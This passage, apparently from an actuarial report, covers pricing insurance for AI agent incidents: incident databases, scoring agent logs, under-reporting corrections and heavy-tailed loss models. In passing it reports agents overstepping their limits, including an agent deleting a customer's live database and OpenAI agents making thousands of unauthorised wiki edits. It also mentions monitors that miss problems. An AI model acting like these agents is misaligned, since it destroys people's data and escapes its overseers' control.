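The share of intellectual property cases depends on which lawsuits a database includes. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re counted more than 700 US lawsuits over generative AI between 2020 and 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). Only 23% of them were patent and copyright claims. Gallagher Re also concluded that companies using other firms' AI tools carry most of the risk. The two studies do not necessarily conflict on that point, since a company can carry a large uninsured risk for years before it appears in any database.

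*Visible to the Court* (2026) shows that attaching damages from court rulings to catalogued incidents would be a poor way to value them, because the two sources cover different mixes of cases. Intellectual property accounts for 29% of the US federal court opinions in the study, but the closest category of incident makes up 0.2% of recorded incidents. Failures and limitations of AI systems, the category nearest to an agent's accident, make up 26% of incidents and have no clear counterpart in the opinions.

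### Why severity grades cannot be averaged

Cataloguers can still grade how bad an incident was when they don't have its dollar cost. The MIT AI Incident Tracker covers ten kinds of harm: physical, infrastructure, property, financial, environmental, malicious content, differential treatment, civil rights, democracy and privacy. Each kind gets three grades, for direct harm, indirect harm and harm that the rater infers from the description. In a database deletion, the lost data might count as direct harm and the rental firms' lost business as indirect. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses the tracker's export of 10 June 2026, which has 1,498 incidents with 30 grades each, or 44,940 grades in total.

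The grades are ordinal, which means that they give an order but no distances. A 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. An average of grades can therefore put two groups of incidents in the wrong order. Take a five-point scale and two invented groups of ten incidents:

| | All ten at grade 3 | Nine at grade 2, one at grade 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Average cost if the grades mean $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000 | $30,000 | $23,000 |
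| Average cost if they mean $1,000, $10,000, $100,000, $1 million and $10 million | $100,000 | $1,009,000 |

Both dollar scales fit the grades perfectly, since each rises from 1 to 5. Under the first, the group with the higher average grade costs more, while under the second it costs a tenth as much. The expected severity is

E[X] = Σ pₖ mₖ, summing over the grades k

where pₖ is the share of incidents at grade k and mₖ is their average cost in dollars. A graded catalogue provides the pₖ, but the mₖ have to come from somewhere else. Nor is there an exchange rate between a 3 for privacy and a 3 for property.

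Giudici and colleagues rank the ten harms with multidimensional versions of the Gini index instead of estimating an expected loss. The Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality, is 0 when a quantity is spread evenly and approaches 1 when it is concentrated. The multidimensional versions treat the direct, indirect and inferred grades together. Environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms have the most concentrated ratings, and Giudici and colleagues suggest that these may deserve a closer look.

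However, ratings can be very concentrated even when total harm is tiny, if nearly every incident gets the lowest score. In an earlier version of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, only one incident scored above 1 (negligible harm) for direct environmental damage. That may be why environmental harm ranks so high.

### Estimating a claim from an agent's log

Xu and colleagues try to put dollar figures on agent incidents without waiting for claims. Their method, trace-economic underwriting, combines the log of what an agent did (its trace) with information about the customer. In their worked example, DataSync, a coding agent fixes how a program reads dates and then runs a migration, a bulk change to the records in a live database.

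A program first labels each action in the log by type, such as reading, writing, sending messages, moving money or deleting. It uses fixed text-matching rules so that an auditor can trace every label. Only two of the ten actions in the DataSync log change anything: a code edit and the migration.

The program then scores each action on five scales. Irreversibility, α, runs from 0 for reading a file through 0.70 for a deletion with a way to restore the data to 1 for a permanent deletion. Blast radius, β, reflects how many files, records, services or outside parties the action affects. The other scales cover how uncertain the agent was (γ), when in the task it acted (δ) and how clearly the log would tie any damage to the agent (ε). The action's score is

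r = α × (w₁σ(β) + w₂γ + w₃δ + w₄ε)

where the weights w depend on the type of work and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For the migration this gives

r = 0.90 × (0.35 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.90) = 0.62

The code edit scores 0.08 and the other eight actions score 0.

The next step combines the action scores into one risk score for the task, R, with 60% of the weight on the average action and 40% on the worst. Here R = 0.6 × 0.07 + 0.4 × 0.62 = 0.29. The probability of a loss is σ(6R − 3), or 22%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is about $6,450. The premium is $12,324, which includes a charge for the worst 5% of outcomes.

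These figures depend on how "worst" is defined. The DataSync calculation uses the single worst action, but in their general description of the loss model, Xu and colleagues average the worst 20% of actions, which here would be two. Averaging two actions would lower the probability to 13% and the expected loss to about $3,800, putting the task below the 15% threshold at which the system in the example stops the migration.

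Severity depends on the customer. Xu and colleagues assume that an agent puts an average of $2,000 of assets at risk when the customer uses it only to look things up, $12,000 in customer support, $35,000 at a software company and $250,000 in financial operations. They also assume that agents interact with live systems more at some customers than at others. The last step applies the deductible, the limit and the discount for weak evidence. A separate term accounts for failures that affect many customers at once.

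The formula always scores reading data as zero, because it multiplies the other factors by irreversibility, which is zero for a read. An agent that pulled up patient records with an ordinary query would add nothing to the score, even though leaks of personal data are among the most familiar claims in cyber insurance.

### Which tests involve real outcomes

Xu and colleagues report several tests, but only one compares the method with something that happened independently of their own rules and judgements.

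| Test | Result | What they compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing 25,000 simulated tasks | Average error falls from $17,700 to $569 | Expected losses set by their simulator |
| Expert audit of 300 logs from coding agents | 295 labels accepted unchanged | A second expert's opinion of labels already filled in |
| Stopping or reviewing risky actions in 1,000 such logs | Average loss in the worst 5% of cases falls by 72% | Losses calculated by their own rules |
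| Predicting failure in 5,000 such logs | AUC of 0.637 | Whether the agent failed its coding task |

The $17,700 is the average error of charging every customer the same price. For each simulated task, the program draws a true probability of failure, then adds a little random noise to it to generate the action scores. The scores in the log are therefore close to the true probability. The $569 shows that the formula can recover that probability from such a log, but real logs may be much less informative.

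The audit used logs of real agent runs, but the experts reviewed suggested labels instead of writing their own, which makes agreement more likely. They fully accepted the reasoning about the loss in 54% of cases and partly accepted it in the rest. Xu and colleagues say that the audit supports the labels but not the size of the losses. They relied on 31 public cases for the dollar scale.

The score has an AUC of 0.637, meaning that it ranks a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one 63.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple statistical model based only on which tools the agent had used reached 0.658, and a neural network trained on the sequence of tool calls reached 0.676. Xu and colleagues accept the lower AUC because a customer or claims adjuster can check how their score was calculated. This is a reasonable trade for an insurance contract,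 but the test measured failed coding tasks, many of which would cost nobody anything.

The probability formula would also need refitting for a fleet like the invented one. It gives a 4.7% chance of a loss even when a log contains no irreversible action (R = 0). Over 10 million tasks a year, that implies at least 470,000 losses, though many might be tiny. The operator recorded 100 losses above $10,000. Xu and colleagues say that a small set of labelled logs is enough to refit the formula. But at one costly incident per 100,000 tasks, a random sample of 5,000 logs would have only about a 5% chance of containing any.

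## What incident databases leave out

The operator of the invented fleet keeps no record of incidents that cost $10,000 or less. This does little harm, because the operator knows the cut-off and can allow for it. Public databases of AI incidents also miss most events, but their contents depend on what journalists notice and what companies disclose rather than on a chosen cut-off.

### Truncated, censored and under-reported losses

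A dataset is left-truncated if it contains no losses below some threshold. An analyst can't tell from it how many smaller losses there were. Censoring destroys less information. If an insurer's file shows only that a claim reached the policy's $1 million limit, the analyst still knows that the event happened and cost at least $1 million.

The chance that anyone reports a loss often rises gradually with its size, without a sharp threshold. A newspaper might ignore most database failures that cost $50,000 but cover nearly every one that costs $50 million.

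Write f(x) for the density of all losses and F(x) for the share of losses at or below x. To fit a distribution, a modeller usually maximises the likelihood, which multiplies together one term for each loss in the data. The right term depends on how the loss got there:

| How the loss entered the data | Term in the likelihood |
|---|---|
| Nothing is missing | f(x) |
| Censored at a limit C | 1 − F(C) |
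| Only losses above H appear | f(x) / (1 − F(H)) |
| A loss of size x appears with probability G(x) | f(x)G(x) / ∫ f(t)G(t) dt |

Dividing by 1 − F(H) makes the density above the threshold add up to 1. The incident count needs a correction too. If incidents follow a Poisson distribution with rate λ, those above the threshold follow one with rate λ(1 − F(H)), so

λ = λ_observed / (1 − F(H))

### A database that starts at $100,000

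Suppose AI agents across an industry cause 1,000 incidents a year. The costs are lognormal, meaning their natural logarithms follow a normal distribution. The median cost is $10,000, and the standard deviation of the logarithms is 2. A database lists only incidents that cost more than $100,000. On the log scale, that threshold is ln(10)/2 = 1.15 standard deviations above the median, so 12.5% of incidents exceed it.

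| | All incidents | Incidents in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,000 | 125 |
| Average cost | $74,000 | $475,000 |
| Total cost | $74 million | $59 million |

The database omits seven in eight incidents but only a fifth of the total loss. It is most misleading when a modeller takes severity from it and frequency from another source, such as test results. Multiplying the database's average loss by all 1,000 incidents gives $475 million, more than six times the true total.

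Fitting an ordinary lognormal to the 125 recorded losses makes very large losses look too rare. With enough data, the fitted median would be about $270,000 and the fitted σ about 0.85, because the absence of small losses makes costs look less varied than they are. Under the fitted model, an incident above $10 million would happen about once in 700 years, when the true rate is about once in four years.

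Ignoring a database's minimum loss threshold can make estimates of extreme losses too low. Some modellers ignored it because they thought small losses could hardly affect an extreme quantile. Chernobai, Menn and colleagues (2010), in *Estimation of operational value-at-risk in the presence of minimum collection threshold*, tested that assumption on public records of losses above $1 million between 1980 and 2002. They fitted a lognormal to 233 losses from outside causes, such as natural disasters and external fraud, with and without a correction for the threshold. The 99% value at risk was $1.7 billion without the correction and $4.3 billion with it. Most of the other distributions they tried also gave figures that were too low without the correction.

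### Estimating what nobody recorded

The correction requires F(H), the share of losses below the threshold, but the data contain no losses there. Two industries with the same incidents above $100,000 would have identical databases even if one had ten times as many incidents below that amount. A modeller can only estimate F(H) by choosing a family of distributions, fitting it to the recorded losses and extending the curve below the threshold.

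The estimated share of missing events can depend heavily on the distribution family chosen for the losses. On the same 233 losses, Chernobai and colleagues estimated that 21% of events were missing if costs were lognormal, 46% if they were Weibull and 92% if they were log-stable. The corrected number of events is therefore between 1.3 and 13 times the recorded number. All three distributions passed the five goodness-of-fit tests reported for these losses, so the recorded losses give little basis for choosing between them.

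For large losses, though, the problem cancels out. The expected number of incidents above any amount x that is itself above H is

λ(1 − F(x)) = λ_observed × (1 − F(x)) / (1 − F(H))

The fraction on the right is the share of recorded losses that exceed x, which a modeller can estimate without data on losses below the threshold. An insurer whose deductible is above the threshold can therefore use the recorded rate and ignore the missing events. This doesn't work for an insurer with a $25,000 deductible if the database starts at $100,000. In the example, that insurer would face about 323 claims, and the database would include only 125 of them.

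Even crude information about small losses helps. A method that Cormack describes in the *Journal of Operational Risk* combines the data above the threshold with the number and total cost of the losses below it. This gives more stable parameter estimates than the truncated likelihood alone, especially when there are few large losses. A company that doesn't want to describe every minor agent incident could still publish those two numbers.

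### How banks pooled their records

Banks faced this problem in the early 2000s while preparing for Basel II. According to Chernobai and colleagues, 59 of the 89 banks in a 2002 survey recorded only losses above about €10,000, and another 13 used a higher threshold. Recording every small loss was expensive, and staff could hide small losses more easily than large ones.

Most banks had too few large losses of their own to fit a curve to, so they turned to consortiums, in which members share loss data, and to commercial databases of public losses. These sources had higher reporting thresholds than the banks did, so simply adding their losses to a bank's own makes large losses look too common. *How to avoid overestimating capital charges for op risk*, by Baud, Frachot and Roncalli, presented a method developed at the French bank Crédit Lyonnais. It fits one distribution to all the losses by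 maximum likelihood, dividing the probability density of each loss by 1 − F(H), the probability that a loss exceeds its source's threshold H.

Okunev's *A Simple Approach to Combining Internal and External Operational Loss Data* offers a shortcut for large datasets. Suppose that 5 of the invented fleet's 100 incidents cost more than $100,000, and the operator joins a pool whose other members contribute 45 incidents, all above that amount. Large incidents now make up 50 of the 145 in the combined list, or 34%, although the fleet's own share is 5%. To correct this, the operator counts each of its 95 smaller incidents ten times, because the pool has given it ten times as many large ones. The share of large incidents returns to 5%, and the operator has 50 of them to study instead of 5.

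Both methods assume that every contributor's losses come from the same distribution. That assumption was doubtful for banks and is more doubtful for agents, since one contributor may let its agents move money while another only lets them draft emails.

Members may also fail to report losses above the threshold. Guillen, Gustafsson and Nielsen, in *Combining underreported internal and external data for operational risk measurement*, treat this as a separate problem from truncation and model both at once. Kiss and Homolya, in *On the optimal design of operational risk data consortiums*, use game theory to study reporting incentives and find that if nobody can detect misreporting, honest reporting is only one of several stable outcomes, even among banks that deal with each other indefinitely. A consortium for AI agent losses would need some way to audit its members.

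### When bigger losses get more attention

There is no fixed threshold above which public data include every loss. In *Using Loss Data to Quantify Operational Risk*, de Fontnouvelle, DeJesus-Rueff and colleagues (2003) used two commercial databases of bank losses above $1 million, which the vendors compiled from news reports, court records and company filings. They assumed that each loss has its own hidden threshold and becomes public only if it exceeds that threshold. G(x) is then the probability that the hidden threshold lies below x, which leads to the last formula in the table above. They published a later version as *Capital and Risk* (2006).

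If large losses follow a Pareto distribution, P(X > x) is proportional to x^(−α), and a smaller tail index α means that extreme losses are more common. If the chance that a loss is reported also rises in proportion to x^c, the recorded losses have a tail index of α − c.

For example, suppose that losses above $1 million have a true tail index of 1.5, and that the public hears of 10% of $1 million losses, 32% of $10 million losses and all losses from $100 million up. The chance of a report then rises with the square root of the loss up to $100 million, so the recorded losses between $1 million and $100 million appear to have a tail index of 1. A modeller who extended that curve would wrongly conclude that the mean loss was infinite. About one in 150 recorded losses exceeds $100 million, compared with one in 1,000 of all losses above $1 million.

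De Fontnouvelle and colleagues found that correcting for the fact that larger losses are more likely to be reported substantially reduced the estimated capital a bank needed. Ignoring this bias therefore makes estimates too high. Chernobai and colleagues found that most of their estimates were too low when they ignored a fixed reporting threshold. A modeller who doesn't know how losses entered a database may not know whether the resulting estimates are too high or too low.

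The two commercial databases agreed closely on US losses, with a median of $6 million in both. This agreement is only weak evidence that the databases are complete, because the vendors used similar sources. Business disruption and system failure, the category closest to an agent deleting a database, was one of the two categories with the fewest recorded losses. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues could not say whether such losses were rare, seldom made public, reported without a dollar figure or filed under another category.

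### AI incidents in the news

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the largest collection of AI incidents, might have had a very different incident count if it had licensed different news sources. It filtered 683 million records, nearly all of them news articles, for reports of AI-related harm, then grouped the 264,776 reports of specific events into 54,386 incidents. About two-thirds of those reports came from a single licensed collection of Chinese news.

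Of the 54,386 incidents, 16,197 have only one report. Since about 30% of the recorded incidents were nearly missed, many others probably received no coverage. But some of the 16,197 may be duplicates. In a test on 351 known incidents, the grouping method produced 476 clusters, so it tends to split one event into several. If it did so at the same rate in the full dataset, the dataset would contain about 40,000 distinct incidents.

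The number of reports per incident has a heavy tail, with a maximum of 151. These counts reflect press attention, so they can't stand in for the distribution of costs. A chatbot that insults a celebrity may get more coverage than an agent that corrupts a manufacturer's accounts. The filter requires a report to identify the main actor, the AI system, and a time or place, so it drops stories about unnamed companies. Zhang and colleagues tell users to treat the counts as observations of the available media, not as a full measure of AI harm.

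Whether an agent incident is recorded may depend as much on the type of failure as on its size. PocketOS's customers noticed within a day that their bookings were gone. An agent that overpays 10,000 suppliers by $300 each costs its operator $3 million, as much as all of the fleet's recorded incidents, but may never cause an outage or a complaint. No single overpayment would reach the operator's $10,000 threshold. A correction based on size alone can't account for losses like these.

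### What companies disclose

Company filings do not reliably fill these gaps. Firms registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose material risks, which are those a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,001 incidents from three public databases with 18,229 filings by 328 companies. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident. In half of those cases, the company had not disclosed that type of risk in its filings from either period.

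Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of incidents in which a system malfunctioned, made errors or came under attack, a higher rate than the average. However, a general warning that AI agents may make mistakes doesn't give a modeller an event or a cost to use. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents. All 1,901 came from databases that rely on media coverage, so the study can't show how many incidents appeared in neither the news nor the filings.

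The materiality threshold also rises with company size. A $50 million loss could bankrupt a start-up but be immaterial to Amazon. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for why Amazon had previously disclosed the relevant risk for only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple for 12 of 72. Private companies don't have to make such filings, and 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents involve no SEC-registered company. The study therefore excludes OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

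OpenAI now publishes some incidents voluntarily, but it started under pressure. In September 2026 outside researchers documented its agents' activity on a German-language coding wiki, where the agents had reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* cites a Reuters report that the company had known about the activity for weeks and had not disclosed it. OpenAI replied that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such events, and it promised to write one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. According to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026), OpenAI published the first six reports under the new framework on 17 September.

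By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company rated two of the latest four as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

These 19 cases usefully describe how agents fail, but they are a poor basis for estimating a rate. The cluster in May and June, like the Kosovo cluster in the AI Incident Database, may partly reflect where someone searched. Larger losses are more likely to appear in the press, but the same may not be true here. Fear of lawsuits may keep the most expensive incidents private, in which case G(x) would fall as x rises.

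The same choices shape other collections. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models), three from an OpenAI blog post and two that companies shared anonymously. Its compilers say they can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept to themselves or failed to catch. A company can miss incidents even when it monitors its agents. In *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI tells developers that its monitor can miss problems.

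### What the law requires companies to report

The rules that determine which incidents enter a database are unknown. Mandatory reporting could in principle replace them with a known threshold, but the main AI laws set their thresholds far above the cost of an ordinary agent incident.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophe; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days |
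| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers, with revenue above $500 million | Critical safety incidents, which the act defines much as California does | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases |

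SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. If an agent destroyed $900 million of data without hurting anyone, its developer would therefore have nothing to report unless the model had also deceived the developer in a way that pointed to a greater danger. The duty to report falls on model developers, so a company that only uses an agent, such as PocketOS, does not have to report anything.

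Article 73 has no dollar threshold, so it gives a modeller no value for H. It covers high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, which usually wouldn't include a coding agent at a software company. The article was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules for most high-risk systems until December 2027, so it will probably produce few reports before then.

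Article 55, a separate part of the EU act, covers providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Fortune (2026) reported that these providers have 15 days to report serious incidents and two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when. No US law required OpenAI to disclose the incident. The Next Web judged that the incident did not fit neatly into the EU's categories, which cover security breaches and serious harm.

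Modellers may never see even the reports that companies have to file. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that Article 73 reports go to the authorities, not to the public. California exempts its reports from public-records requests and plans to publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027.

The thresholds make sense for laws meant to warn governments of disasters, but they produce almost no data on losses. Under the lognormal cost distribution used earlier, about one incident in 230 million would exceed $1 billion. California requires a report of every collision involving a self-driving test car, which is much closer to what an insurer would need.

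## Why the largest loss dominates the total

The estimate that one incident in 230 million costs more than $1 billion assumes that costs follow a lognormal distribution. If costs above $10,000 follow a power law instead, the figure could be one in 32 million or one in 32,000, depending on a single parameter. An operator or insurer could not tell from a year's records which figure is right, but the amount of money they need for a very bad year depends on it.

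### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a severity distribution is P(X > x), the chance that an incident costs more than x, when x is large. An exponential distribution with mean m has the tail e^(−x/m), so the chance falls by a factor of about 2.7 with each additional m dollars. A heavy tail falls more slowly than any exponential tail.

Most of the heavy-tailed distributions that modellers use belong to a class that mathematicians call subexponential. Böcker and Klüppelberg (2005), in *Operational VaR*, define it by comparing the sum of n independent losses with the largest of them:

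P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > x) / P(max(X₁, …, Xₙ) > x) → 1 as x → ∞

For a large enough x, the total loss is hardly more likely to exceed x than the largest single loss is. Lognormal and Pareto distributions have this property, but the exponential distribution does not.

Power laws are the heaviest tails in common use. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, write them as

P(X > x) = L(x) / x^α

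where L changes so slowly that L(tx)/L(x) approaches 1 for every fixed t > 0. The exponent α is the tail index. Doubling x divides the chance by roughly 2^α, whether x is $1 million or $1 billion. In a lognormal tail, each doubling cuts the chance by more than the one before.

The tail index α also determines which averages are finite. For a power law, the average of X^k is finite if k is below α and infinite if k is above it. The simplest power law is the Pareto distribution, P(X > x) = (θ/x)^α for x ≥ θ. Its variance is infinite when α is 2 or less, and its mean is infinite when α is 1 or less. A lognormal distribution always has a finite mean and variance.

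When α is above 1, the Pareto mean is αθ/(α − 1). With θ = $10,000 and α = 1.5, the mean is $30,000. The even fleet has the same mean, since each of its incidents costs $10,000 plus an exponential amount averaging $20,000. With 100 incidents a year, both fleets lose an average of $3 million annually. But an incident above $1 million happens on average once every ten years in the Pareto fleet, compared with once every 30 billion billion years or so in the even fleet.

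Incidents costing more than $1 million would average $1.02 million in the even fleet and $3 million in the Pareto fleet. Peters, Targino and Shevchenko (2013), in *Understanding Operational Risk Capital Approximations*, warn that losses already known to be significant are "probably worse than you think" when the distribution has a heavy tail like the Pareto fleet's.

### Why a huge total usually means one huge incident

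If costs are subexponential and x is large, the annual total S satisfies

P(S > x) ≈ λP(X > x)

The right-hand side is the expected number of incidents above x in a year. When such incidents are very rare, that number is almost the same as the chance of having at least one. The total therefore exceeds x about as often as a single incident does. Mathematicians call this the single-big-jump principle, and it holds for both Poisson and negative binomial counts.

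The Pareto fleet is far more likely to lose more than $20 million in a year through one incident than through several smaller ones. It can expect an incident above $20 million about once every 900 years, but two incidents above $10 million each in the same year only once in 200,000 years. Losses of this size divided among more incidents are rarer still.

In the even fleet, a large total is more likely to come from several moderately large losses than from one very large loss. For an exponential tail, e^(−2a/m) = (e^(−a/m))². Leaving aside the fixed $10,000, this means that one particular incident is exactly as likely to exceed 2a as two particular incidents are to exceed a each. A year with 100 incidents contains 4,950 pairs, so there are far more ways to reach the total with two incidents than with one. The even fleet's worst years therefore have more incidents than usual, and many of those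 incidents cost somewhat more than usual.

### From the principle to a formula

Böcker and Klüppelberg turn this principle into a formula for the value at risk at level q, which S exceeds with probability 1 − q. With F(x) for the share of incidents that cost x or less,

1 − q ≈ λ(1 − F(x))

and solving for x gives the single-loss approximation:

VaR_q(S) ≈ F⁻¹(1 − (1 − q)/λ)

For the fleet at the 99.9% level, (1 − q)/λ is 0.001/100, or one in 100,000. At 100 incidents a year, the fleet would have 100,000 incidents in 1,000 years. The formula gives the cost that one of those incidents can be expected to exceed, but the operator's records contain only 100 incidents.

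For Pareto costs, the formula becomes

VaR_q(S) ≈ θ(λ/(1 − q))^(1/α)

Böcker and Klüppelberg point out that only the tail of the severity distribution matters for the value at risk at very high levels, so a modeller who wants only this number doesn't need to fit the small losses well. The frequency affects it only through its average, so the fleet's uneven monthly counts, which widened the range for next year's number of incidents, have almost no effect on it.

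The formula ignores the cost of the ordinary incidents that happen in the same year as the disaster. Böcker and Sprittulla (2006) refined it for severities with a finite mean. Opdyke (2016), in *Fast, Accurate, Straightforward Extreme Quantiles of Compound Loss Distributions*, gives a version that simply adds the expected annual loss, with μ for the average cost of an incident:

VaR_q(S) ≈ F⁻¹(1 − (1 − q)/λ) + λμ

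Böcker and Sprittulla's findings were mostly empirical. Degen later justified them mathematically in *The Calculation of Minimum Regulatory Capital using Single-Loss Approximations*.

### The fleet's 1,000-year loss

The table applies both versions to a fleet with 100 incidents a year and Pareto costs starting at $10,000.

| | α = 1.5 | α = 1.2 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected annual loss | $3 million | $6 million | Infinite |
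| Most likely cost of the year's largest incident | $153,000 | $280,000 | $727,000 |
| 99.9% VaR, single-loss approximation | $21.5 million | $147 million | $3.6 billion |
| 99.9% VaR with the mean correction | $24.5 million | $153 million | Not applicable |
| Effect of doubling the number of tasks on the single-loss figure | × 1.6 | × 1.8 | × 2.2 |

At α = 1.5, the fleet needs $24.5 million to cover its losses in 999 years out of 1,000. The even fleet, which has the same number of incidents and the same average cost, needs $4.2 million.

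Changing α from 1.5 to 0.9 multiplies the value at risk by 167, but it multiplies the most likely cost of the year's largest incident by less than five. The formula for that cost also comes from Böcker and Klüppelberg. An operator whose worst incident last year cost $300,000 could have any of these three tails.

If the fleet takes on twice as many similar tasks, λ doubles and the single-loss figure rises by a factor of 2^(1/α), from $21.5 million to $34.2 million at α = 1.5. Lowering α from 1.5 to 1.2 multiplies the figure by 6.8. To get the same increase from frequency alone, the fleet would need about 1,780 incidents a year instead of 100. A fivefold error in λ, in either direction, moves the figure only to $7.4 million or $63 million. An insurer with limited research time should therefore devote more of it to estimating the tail than the incident rate.

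A tail index below 1 is plausible. The published estimates that Chen and Wang list include 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' operational losses, 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and 0.65 for detected fraud in firms.

### When the mean is infinite

At α = 0.9, the value at risk is still finite, but the expected loss is infinite. The average recorded cost would typically be around $90,000 with 100 incidents and around $300,000 with 100,000, and would keep rising without limit as more incidents were recorded. It would rise in jumps caused by single large losses. In about one year in 40, one incident would cost more than $100 million and raise that year's average from around $90,000 to more than $1 million.

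When the mean loss is infinite, simulation doesn't help, because the average of the simulated years never converges. Expected shortfall is infinite too. Even when the mean is finite, a low tail index α makes expected shortfall very large. For a Pareto-like tail, it is roughly α/(α − 1) times the value at risk, or three times at α = 1.5 and six times at α = 1.2.

Real losses are finite, since no company can lose more money than exists. Chen and Wang accept this but defend infinite-mean models on the grounds that they often fit the data better. They add that imposing a maximum can give varying or misleading results. For the fleet at α = 0.9, raising the cap on each incident from $100 million to $100 billion raises the expected annual loss from $16 million to $41 million. A modeller who can't justify one cap over the other doesn't know the expected loss, even though it is finite.

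### When pooling makes things worse

Insurance normally works because independent losses average out. Suppose that n operators each face one loss from the same Pareto distribution and agree to share the total equally. Each then pays the average. By the single-big-jump principle, the average exceeds a large amount x mainly when one of the n losses exceeds nx, so

P(average > x) ≈ nP(X > nx) = n^(1−α) P(X > x)

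When ten operators share their losses, each pays only a tenth of a huge loss but shares in ten times as many losses. The chance that a member pays more than x falls by about two-thirds at α = 1.5, because the smaller share outweighs the larger number of losses, but rises by about a quarter at α = 0.9, where the reverse is true.

The capital needed by ten independent fleets like the one above follows the same pattern, again using the single-loss approximation. At α = 1.5, the fleets need $215 million in total if each holds its own capital and $100 million if they pool their losses. At α = 0.9, they need $36 billion separately and $46 billion together.

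Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, in *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk*, raised the problem of infinite-mean losses for banks after analyses of operational losses had been published. Ibragimov (2009), in *Portfolio diversification and value at risk under thick-tailedness*, showed that diversification is still preferable when tails are moderately heavy, but not when they are extremely heavy. Chen (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved a stronger result for independent Pareto losses with infinite means. A weighted average of these losses is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given amount, not just very large amounts, so anyone who prefers smaller losses is better off bearing one loss than sharing several. According to *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025), later work extended the result to Pareto losses with different distributions,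 and *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (2026) notes that it also holds for some losses that tend to offset each other.

*On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean* (2025) attributes these findings to a change in the meaning of "risk". The standard case for diversification concerns how far losses spread around their mean, while the newer results concern how large the losses are. This distinction clarifies the mathematics but would be of little help to an insurer, which has to pay the losses whatever their spread.

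Pooling can raise the value at risk even when losses have a maximum, provided that the maximum is high enough, as Ibragimov and Walden (2007) proved in *The limits of diversification when losses may be large*. For α = 0.85 and a 1% chance of exceeding the value at risk, their formula guarantees this for two risks if the maximum is at least about 2,700 times the value at risk of one, and for 35 risks if it is at least about 25,000 times. They caution that these thresholds come from rough bounds and that the true ones may be considerably lower. But with any fixed maximum, pooling helps once there are enough risks.

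Pooling can also raise value at risk when losses are much less extreme than this. Degen (2010), in *Diversification Benefits*, concluded that this happens at the 99.9% level more often than people commonly believe, even with finite means. The lumpy fleet from earlier, in which one incident in 1,000 costs $10.02 million, is an example at the 90% level. Its value at risk was $2.5 million, because the chance of a huge incident in a year was just under 10%. Two such fleets together have an 18% chance of at least one huge incident, and their joint value at risk is about $14 million, compared with $5 million when their separate values are added. Pooling lowers their expected shortfall, so the increase comes from the choice of risk measure. When the mean is infinite, expected shortfall is infinite too and can't be used to judge whether pooling reduces risk.

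### Where the approximation fails

The single-loss approximation works badly when the tail is too light. For the even fleet, it gives a 99.9% value at risk of about $240,000, although the fleet loses $3 million in an average year. It also works badly for a power law with a moderate tail index. At α = 3, it gives $464,000 for a fleet that would lose $1.5 million in an average year, because the largest incident in such a fleet is only a small part of a bad year's losses.

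At α = 2, the single-loss figure is $3.2 million and the mean correction adds $2 million. Degen simulated sums of up to 100 Pareto losses with this tail index and found that the uncorrected formula "vastly underestimates" the capital a bank needs. At least one "systemically important" bank was using this formula to calculate its regulatory capital.

A high incident rate makes the error worse. For Poisson counts and Pareto costs, Degen's analysis puts the relative shortfall at roughly the expected annual loss divided by the single-loss figure, which is

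λ^(1−1/α) (1 − q)^(1/α) / (1 − 1/α)

For the fleet at α = 1.5, this comes to 14%. It grows with the cube root of λ, so a model of a whole industry could be badly wrong. With 100,000 incidents a year, the formula would give $2.2 billion, less than the $3 billion the industry would lose in an average year. Adding the average annual loss to the formula's result corrects most of the error.

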